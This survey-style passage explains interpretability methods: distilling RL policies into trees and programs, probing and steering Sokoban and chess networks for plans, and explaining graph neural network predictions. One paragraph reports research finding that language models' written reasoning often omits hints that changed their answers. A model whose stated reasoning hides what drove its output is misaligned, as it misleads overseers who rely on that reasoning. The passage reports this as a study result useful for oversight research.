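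*See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) found that vision-language models playing Breakout are similarly sensitive to errors in object coordinates. Once the coordinates were off by roughly 32 to 40 pixels, supplying them gave no clear advantage over the image alone. A learned detector also leaves part of the policy unexplained, because it is itself a neural network.

### How readable is a readable policy?

Working out a single decision can take much less effort than reading the whole policy. A balanced decision tree with 769 nodes contains 384 comparisons, but a person needs only about nine of them to work out one decision. Counting nodes, the usual measure, captures only the effort of reading the whole tree.

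In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the interpretability of policies without human participants. They rewrite each policy as plain Python with every operation spelled out, then use the running time per action to estimate the effort of working out one decision and the file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had.

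One of their examples is a policy for Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. With $p$ for position and $v$ for velocity, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left} &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push} &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{right} &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $p = -0.5$, a car moving right with $v = 0.01$ gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. With $v = -0.01$ the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and it pushes left. The car pushes the way it is already moving, which builds up speed. The sums are easy, but the strategy isn't obvious from the nine numbers.

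Kohler and colleagues distilled existing agents into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees took less time per decision than neural networks, but some networks were shorter to read in full. The best type varied by task, with a tree offering the best trade-off between readability and return in Pong and a small network in Lunar Lander. The distilled policies almost always matched the original agents on simple control tasks, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

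*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports similar limits. With tree size capped at 1,024, the initial trees scored 5,023 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 8,898 for the network, and 1,815 on a walking robot, compared with 3,917. On most of the simpler tasks, the trees came close to the networks.

Kohler and colleagues' results broadly agree with earlier user studies, but running time can't measure whether a person understands the inputs, because a computer takes as long to answer a question about "vertical speed" as one about "feature 13".

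### SILVER and ReShap: surrogates for agents that see pixels

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER for simple tasks with two actions. It uses Shapley values to select the training data for a surrogate model. Qian and Zhao (2026) extended it to Atari games in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. A network condenses the screen into 16 numbers, and the method computes each number's Shapley value for the agent's action. It uses these values to group the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state about equally far from both centres and records which action the agent takes there. It then fits a tree or a regression to these states and actions.

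Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, which makes $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairs, and RoadRunner has 18 actions, which makes 153. With one state per pair, the surrogate learns a whole game from 36 or 153 states. These states should lie where the agent switches between actions, but a state can be equally far from two centres without being near such a switch.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped this selection. It fits the surrogate to all the states the agent visits in 1,000 episodes and uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter. Unlike VIPER, it doesn't run the surrogate to collect new states. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's. PPO and A2C are policy-gradient methods.

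| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

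The table omits the A2C agents in the two Atari games because they took the same action at every step, so any surrogate could match them. Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. If actions 2 and 8 fit a state equally well, it may output 5, which is an unrelated move.

The Atari trees are hard to call interpretable. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues had a language model put this into words, but the result still referred to feature 13, and they acknowledge that the Atari features have no clear meaning. The Lunar Lander tree is much easier to interpret. If the craft is falling fast enough and isn't rotating above a certain speed, it fires the main engine. The researchers measured returns and fidelity on the full trees, but the printed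 trees that people can read are cut off at three levels.

In both papers' human studies, participants used a Ms. Pac-Man tree to work out the tree's action in four states, then rated their trust in it. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. Following a tree mostly requires comparing numbers, so a correct answer is weak evidence that someone understands the agent. Neither study tested another kind of surrogate.

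Another problem with the ReShap study is that its participants seem to have answered questions about the older tree from the SILVER paper. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. These values fit the thresholds of the SILVER tree, but the thresholds in ReShap's own Ms. Pac-Man example are all below 21.

### What agreement with the network shows

Fidelity, for a surrogate policy, is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the network:

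$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

A surrogate with higher fidelity, meaning it agrees with the agent in more states, can earn a much lower return than one with lower fidelity. For the Lunar Lander DQN agent, ReShap's tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned less than half its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned almost twice the return. Qian and Zhao report a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity that played badly, and another with 54.7% that outscored its agent. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for a surrogate that will replace the network, but one meant to explain the network should be judged mainly on fidelity.

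Even a surrogate with high fidelity can behave very differently from the original policy over a whole run. If it agrees on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it agrees on all 200 steps of a run is $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example from pole balancing. The tree's forces broadly followed the network's on stored states, but when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, whereas the network pushed smoothly.

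A bigger surrogate doesn't necessarily help. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree of 199 nodes to imitate a neural network that controls a power grid. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees, with over 190,000 nodes in total, matched it in only 63.3%. They suggest that the forest averaged out inconsistent training labels, which came from random draws of the network's action.

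For any decision, a user can run both the original policy and its readable version, and discard the explanation if they disagree. But agreement doesn't show that they act for the same reason. In ordinary Pong, a tree that follows the ball would often agree with a network that follows the opponent's paddle, because the ball and the paddle move together. The tree would give the wrong reason for the network's moves, and the difference would appear only if someone hid the opponent.

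### Does a verified policy need any further explanation?

People who deploy the small policy itself can reply that it doesn't have to match a network, and that nobody needs a reason for each move if a solver has proved that the policy never loses. This seems right for toy Pong, where the proof covers infinitely many starting states, which no collection of saliency maps could do.

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and it needs a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues found that a tree and a network both balanced a pole with a perfect return but were unstable, so they didn't reliably bring the system back to its balance point. Someone had to think to check for stability. Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries that cover all risks is an open problem.

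A solver can check a policy even if people can't read it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes for each agent, which is more than anyone would want to read. Even a short tree gives only the conditions for an action, so a user who wants to know which later reward the action is meant to earn still needs a forecast of outcomes.

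If the network stays in use, neither proofs about the tree nor flaws found in it carry over to the network. The network used to train the toy Pong tree did not lose from the state where the tree failed, but the researchers could not tell whether it lost from other states.

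## What does the agent's network compute before it acts?

A readable copy of a policy can choose the same actions as the network but compute them differently, so some researchers study the network's activations, the numbers its units output while processing an observation. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from these numbers, then change the numbers and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the concept would predict. The most detailed work of this kind is on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their networks plan routes for the boxes before the agent moves.

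### Reading a concept, then changing it

A linear probe computes one score for each class $k$ of a concept,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ a list of weights found by training. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. Suppose the concept is which way the agent will turn at the next junction, and the activations are $g = (1, 2)$. With $w_{\text{left}} = (0.5, 1)$ and $w_{\text{right}} = (1, -1)$, the scores are 2.5 and −1, so the answer is "left".

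A probe may answer correctly by deriving the concept itself from parts of the input that the network merely passes along. Researchers therefore train another probe on the raw input. If it does equally well, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network has computed the concept.

Even if a probe easily beats this baseline, the network may not use the concept. Later layers may not use the information the probe detects, or the probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the concept. In CoinRun, for example, a probe trained to detect the coin could succeed by using the network's representation of the wall beside it.

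To test for use, researchers add the probe's weights to the activations and let the network continue from there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

In the example, adding $w_{\text{right}}$ once gives $(2, 1)$, with scores of 2 for left and 1 for right. Adding it twice gives $(3, 0)$, with scores of 1.5 for left and 3 for right, so the probe now predicts "right". If the agent also turns right, the representation probably influences the turn. Any large disturbance might change what an agent does, so researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

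### Chess concepts, a maze and look-ahead

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed the system's network for many human chess concepts and charted which layers each one appeared in and when during training. The probes showed what information the network contained, but not how it used that information to choose a move.

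*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent from research on goal misgeneralisation that looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers found eleven channels in its network that track where the cheese is. A channel consists of one number, computed by the network, for each position in a grid. Editing these channels partly controlled where the agent went, so they do affect its behaviour. However, the network could track the cheese's location without working out a route to it.

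In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for something closer to planning in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. They examined the network without the search. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one finds hard.

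Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe the three kinds of evidence in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The first came from activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a slightly changed position, for example with a piece removed, then copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original board and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. (If its probability drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the log-odds drop from $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to 0.) Patching the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Second, cutting a connection that carries information from that square back to the first move's square also had a large effect. Third, probes could predict that later move from the activations.

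This is good evidence that the network represents a move beyond the one it is about to make. It doesn't show how the network finds that later move or whether it compares alternatives.

### Probing a Sokoban agent for its plan

In Sokoban, a player on an 8-by-8 grid must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no explicit world model, meaning no separate component built to predict how the board will change. Its recurrent network has three layers, and each runs three times (three "ticks") per move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square, so its memory has the same layout as the board. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

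Agents of this type solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives the network extra time to compute. This had suggested that the agents plan, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

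The researchers guessed that a plan would take the form of a map, and defined two concepts for each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never, where "never" means the agent won't do so again. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

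The smallest probes read the 32 numbers at a single square and have $32 \times 5 = 160$ weights. Larger ones read a 3-by-3 patch and have 1,440 weights. The baseline probes read the same squares of the raw board. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000.

Most squares belong to the class "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. The F1 score avoids this problem. For the class "up", it is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the probe's "up" answers are correct, and how many of the true "up" squares it finds. The macro F1 score is the plain average over all five classes. Averaging the class scores that Bush and colleagues report gives these values:

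| Concept and probe | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's steps, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box pushes, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box pushes, 3-by-3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Enlarging the patch from one square to 3-by-3 helps the baseline far more than it helps the other probes, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. The one-square baseline is easy to beat because an empty square gives almost no information about where a box will go. The 3-by-3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the other probes still do much better.

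The network apparently represents where things will move, but not as a sequence of actions with fixed times. To test whether it stores a list of its next ten actions, the researchers used probes that had 10,240 weights and read a whole layer. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

### A search from both ends

Drawing the probe's predictions as arrows on the board shows how the plan develops from tick to tick. A chain of arrows grows forward from a box in some levels and backward from a target in others, and several chains can grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method of searching for a route from both ends until the two parts meet.

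In one level the researchers designed, the arrows initially led a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. This route couldn't work because a box in the corridor would stop the agent from getting behind it to push it further. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. The researchers interpret such changes as the agent evaluating its plan.

These examples are suggestive, but a person chose them and interpreted the arrows. A measurement over 1,000 episodes is stronger evidence that the plan improves gradually. The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the F1 scores of the decoded plan rose over those ticks. This fits a search that refines its plan, but it doesn't establish that the search runs in both directions.

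Bush and colleagues used interventions to test whether the agent acts on the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route, and a direction vector to start the agent or the box along the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

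| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so the difference between the rows matters more than the success rate. For box routes, the difference is about 25 percentage points in layer 1 and 76 in layer 3. The one-square probe for box pushes was most accurate in layer 2, but the interventions worked best in layer 3, so a probe's accuracy in a layer is a poor guide to how much that layer controls the agent's behavior.

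Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a network without recurrence, where the plan improved from layer to layer. The method worked less well in Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts. Probes for the agent's steps found little until the researchers limited them to the next 16 moves, and even then the researchers thought they were reading only something correlated with the real plan. Sokoban's grid and simple local rules suit this network unusually well, and the researchers leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

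### Path channels and plan-extension kernels

Bush and colleagues described the search from its results. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the weights of another network with the same design. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state by hand and found that they could read much of the plan without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They call 59 of the channels path channels because these hold the routes of boxes and of the agent. Of the other 37, some mark targets or pick out the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

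The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each square's new value depends on the squares around it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the algorithm as follows:

1. The input weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and switch on path channels beside them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen each path by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other kernels let a path turn, but their weights are smaller, so a path usually runs straight until something is in the way.
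3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each channel suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. A last group of channels picks out the planned move at the agent's own square, and the network outputs that action.

The kernels encode which square a box reaches when it moves right, so they contain part of a world model that nobody built in. They also explain why the network fails on boards much bigger than the 10-by-10 ones (including the outer walls) it trained on. Its paths fade before the two ends meet. To use invented numbers, if each extension keeps 80% of the previous square's value, only about 4% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 54%. When Taufeeque and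 colleagues multiplied the real network's recurrent weights by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15. Scaling them up further could make the plan chaotic. The successful repair is strong evidence for the explanation, because it follows from the proposed mechanism and would be hard to guess from the agent's behaviour.

In other experiments, erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. The path channels outnumber the others, which could explain part of this gap, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

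The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and a probe for box movement in 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also put weight on channels that are merely correlated with the plan. Such channels help a probe predict, but changing them does little to the action. (The agent channels score lower than the box channels because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.)

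To test the backtracking in step 3, they found cases where part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative value, and made that value positive. That part of the plan remained in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. They note that negative values in the second group are also used for other things, such as settling conflicts between directions. The backtracking account is therefore better supported for distant moves. Four more separately trained networks developed similar channels and kernels.

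The account also predicts that the agent will sometimes choose a longer route, even though each step slightly reduces its reward, because none of the path channels seems to measure length. It usually takes the shorter one only because that route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level in which a 13-square route and a 7-square route each had two squares left to fill in, and the network chose the longer one. They call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and they argue that the path values work somewhat like action values. The search is well documented, but calling the path values action values is more of an interpretation, since they don't track the discounted reward.

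The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box for a while, moving another, and returning to the first, but the account still doesn't explain when or how it switches. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle by a single square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. When the researchers predicted the channels' activations from the board and the agent's later moves, the correlation was 66.4% for box channels and 50.8% for agent channels. They consider these figures lower bounds because the prediction was linear and couldn't capture routes the network considered and rejected, but the labels still leave out a good part of what the channels do.

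### A correct plan that the network overrides

In Sokoban, changing the plan usually changed the behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues show that a network can also compute a good move but then play a different one. They returned to Leela and used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations into the network's output stage, as if the remaining layers contributed nothing. This gives a preferred move for every layer.

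In many puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the network's final output was different. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Because a middle layer might sometimes find the right move by luck, they kept only puzzles in which the full network would find the rest of the winning line after the first move. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, look-ahead seemed to work much as it does in puzzles the network solves.

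The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their view that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, because a push towards aggressive play would help with puzzles that mostly require sacrifices, whatever caused the original mistakes.

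The result means that finding a plan inside a network does not show that the network will act on it. The plan may be real and may influence the output, but something else in a later layer can still override it. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of who will win favoured the correct move over the one it played.

### Who chooses the concepts?

Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban plan because they guessed what form it would take. If they had only looked for a list of actions, they would have found little. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI systems can make such guesses. Du and Chung gave a group of agents the research question and a trained Sokoban network, but no internet access, and counted how many of the 11 main findings in Bush and colleagues' paper the agents reached.

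The agents recovered 75.8% on average. They were better at probing than at interventions, and they did not find the search from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts early on. Some caution is warranted because Chung co-wrote both papers and the models may have seen the original during training. But the scores suggest that probing is becoming easier to automate, while working out the algorithm still takes people.

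### Does a language model's written reasoning explain its actions?

The largest policies trained by reinforcement learning are now language models. Their actions are words or pieces of words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer or use a tool. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's changes of plan to the way the language model DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself in writing. Written reasoning is much easier to read than path channels, and it can affect the answer because the model takes it as input for the words that follow. But it is also part of the policy's output, and it may leave out things that influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time in many settings. The reasoning is therefore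 better treated as evidence to be tested, for example by editing a step and checking whether the action changes. Explanations from inside the network cannot yet take its place. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that the mechanisms behind these agents' failures in realistic environments are still largely unknown.

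## Which nodes and edges drive a graph network's prediction?

Most methods for explaining a GNN return an explanatory subgraph, a set of nodes and edges from the input graph that is meant to explain a prediction. The obvious method, scoring each edge separately and keeping those with the highest scores, can fail even when only two edges matter.

### Why single edges mislead

Suppose a GNN outputs 1 for molecules it classifies as toxic and 0 for all others. In molecule A, either of two bonds is enough for an output of 1, while in molecule B, two bonds must both be present.

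| | A: either bond is enough | B: both bonds are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output after deleting one bond | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each bond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output after deleting both bonds | 1 | 1 |

In molecule A, deleting one bond changes nothing because the other is still there, so a program that deletes bonds one at a time would score both as unimportant. Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging each bond's contribution over the two orders in which the bonds can be added. The first bond added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each bond averages 0.5. In molecule B, the second bond added raises the output instead, and each bond again averages 0.5. The Shapley values are the same even though the network needs only one bond in A and both in B.

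The nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, is one such group in real molecules, and chemists associate it with mutations. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* that its bonds lose their meaning when a method scores them separately.

### GNNExplainer: a mask for one prediction

GNNExplainer scores all edges together. It looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the predicted label $Y$:

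$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the task is to find a subgraph that makes the network's prediction as certain as possible. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 if the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 if it gives one of them 0.9.

A network can also be certain of the wrong class. The version that people run in practice therefore maximises the probability of the class $y$ that the network originally predicted. Trying every subgraph would take too long, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1:

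1. Take the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. For a node in a $k$-layer network, this is everything within $k$ edges.
2. Give every edge a starting mask value.
3. Run the trained GNN with each message multiplied by its edge's mask value.
4. Adjust the mask values by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the GNN's own weights alone, and repeat.
5. Drop the edges with low values.

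He, Mishne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the loss that most implementations use:

$$L(\Omega) = -\log P(y \mid \Omega) + \alpha \sum_{e} \omega_e - \frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{e}\big[\omega_e \log \omega_e + (1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the whole mask, $\omega_e$ is the value for edge $e$, and $|E|$ is the number of edges. The second term penalises large explanations. The third is an entropy penalty, which is highest when every value is 0.5 and zero when every value is 0 or 1. It therefore pushes each edge to be either included in the explanation or left out.

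For one experiment, He, Mishne and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library, with $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$. Suppose a mask keeps four edges completely, drops the rest, and gives the original class a probability of 0.8. With these settings, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 + 4 \times 0.005 = 0.243$. Two more edges would add 0.01 to the penalty, so they would lower the loss only if they raised the probability above 0.808.

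GNNExplainer can also learn a mask for node features. It replaces masked features with values drawn from the data, because setting them to zero could miss an important feature whose value is already near zero. Like the marginal approach to Shapley values, this can produce odd combinations of feature values.

The soft mask has a weak theoretical basis. It treats edges as independent, and it replaces an average over many subgraphs with one averaged graph, which assumes that the neural network is a convex function when it isn't. *GNNExplainer* states this limitation and reports that the method often found good explanations anyway. On synthetic graphs, the method beat the alternatives available in 2019 by up to 43.0% in accuracy.

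In the two-bond example, the mask distinguishes the molecules. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two mask values, and let the probability of "toxic" be $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ in molecule A and $ab$ in molecule B. For molecule B, the mask has to keep both bonds. For molecule A, the penalty is 0.005 for keeping one bond and 0.01 for keeping both, so the best mask keeps one. Which one it keeps depends on the starting values, and either is sufficient for the prediction. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the objective captures sufficiency. The objective doesn't measure whether the prediction needs the chosen edges, and in molecule A neither bond is necessary because the other is enough.

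### PGExplainer and GraphMask: train once, explain many predictions

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every prediction. At one second per mask, explaining a million predictions would take more than eleven days. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, has the same objective but trains one small network to produce the masks for all predictions.

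For each edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, this network reads the final states $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN computed and outputs a score $\omega_{ij}$. To explain the label of a node $v$, it also reads $z_v$, because an edge may matter for one node and not for another. (The attention weights of a GAT lack this flexibility: in a given layer, an edge has the same weight whichever node's label one wants to explain.) During training, the program turns each score into a nearly on-or-off edge weight:

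$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\tau$ is the temperature. For an edge with a score of 1, $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives a weight of 0.73 at temperature 1 and almost exactly 1 at temperature 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the weights are 0.40 and 0.02. At low temperatures, this edge is on in about 73% of draws, and the formula still has a gradient from which the network can learn. The training loss compares the GNN's prediction on the sampled graph with its original prediction. According to *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the loss also includes a penalty that keeps the subgraph sparse.

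After training, an explanation takes only one pass through the small network. But the method makes a stronger assumption, that the program can draw each edge independently once it has the scores. In molecule A, independent draws can't express "one bond or the other". If both bonds have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the samples contain neither, so training tends to raise both probabilities. If the two bonds join atoms with identical states, PGExplainer must give them the same score. It therefore shows both, which is arguably more informative than GNNExplainer's arbitrary choice. However, the states come from the complete graph, so an edge's score can depend on parts of the graph that the explanation leaves out.

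GraphMask also trains once, but it masks each message in each layer separately, so it can show that an edge matters in the first layer but not in the second. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) use hard gates, which can shut a message off completely. They apply the method to two graph-based language models, one that works out who did what to whom in a sentence and another that answers questions, and identify the types of edges and the paths each model relies on.

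### SubgraphX: search connected subgraphs

In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) present SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs instead of using masks. It looks for a good subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* describes a tree whose root is the complete input graph, where each step down removes nodes in a way that leaves a connected subgraph. The search spends most of its time on branches that have scored well so far and some on branches it has hardly tried.

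The score is a Shapley value that treats the candidate subgraph as a single part. In both molecules, the two bonds together get 1, because adding them as a unit raises the output from 0 to 1, while one bond on its own gets 0.5. The score therefore favours keeping the pair, whether or not both bonds are necessary. To save time, Yuan and colleagues count only interactions within the distance the GNN's layers can cover.

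Requiring connected subgraphs can shorten the search, depending on the graph's shape. A chain of 20 nodes has over a million possible sets of nodes but only 210 connected subgraphs. A star, with one central node joined to 19 others, still has more than 524,000 connected subgraphs. The requirement also rules out some correct answers. If a prediction depends on two groups at opposite ends of a molecule, SubgraphX can show both only by including every atom on some path between them.

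Scoring is also slow. If a search tries 500 subgraphs and estimates each Shapley value from 100 samples, with two network runs per sample, one explanation takes 100,000 runs. By comparison, GNNExplainer ran for 100 steps per explanation in one experiment by He, Mishne and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues call SubgraphX's running time acceptable, which seems fair for a few molecules but not for a million predictions.

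### Gradients, and relevance along walks

The method that needs the least computation gives each edge a weight of 1 and takes the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. One backward pass scores all the edges. *GNNExplainer* rejected gradients because they can be very large over only very small intervals, and so predict poorly what happens when an edge is removed. In the two molecules, the gradients equal the effects of deleting one bond: 0 and 0 in A, 1 and 1 in B.

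Edge scores also don't show which route information took. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) scores walks instead. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer, and it may include the same node more than once. The paper's method, GNN-LRP, scores each walk using layer-wise relevance propagation, which Beylier and colleagues used on Atari agents.

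A small linear network shows the idea. Node $v$ has neighbours $a$ and $b$, and both are also neighbours of $c$. The first layer multiplies every message by 0.5, the second by 2, and nodes send no messages to themselves. The inputs are 1 at $v$ and 3 at $c$. Four walks end at $v$ after two layers:

| Walk | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $c \to a \to v$ | 3 × 0.5 × 2 | 3 |
| $c \to b \to v$ | 3 × 0.5 × 2 | 3 |
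| $v \to a \to v$ | 1 × 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| $v \to b \to v$ | 1 × 0.5 × 2 | 1 |

They add up to the output, 8. A score of 6 for node $c$ would be correct but would not show that its information arrives by two routes.

For nonlinear networks, GNN-LRP replaces the simple products with propagation rules. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives an example rule that uses $W + \gamma \max(0, W)$ in place of the weights $W$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a weight of 2 becomes 3 and a weight of −2 stays at −2, so positive contributions count for more. The result depends on the rule the researcher chooses.

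The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every node has four neighbours, 1,024 walks end at each node after five layers. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, find the most relevant walks without listing every walk. Their search is exact for walks through individual neurons and approximate for walks through nodes.

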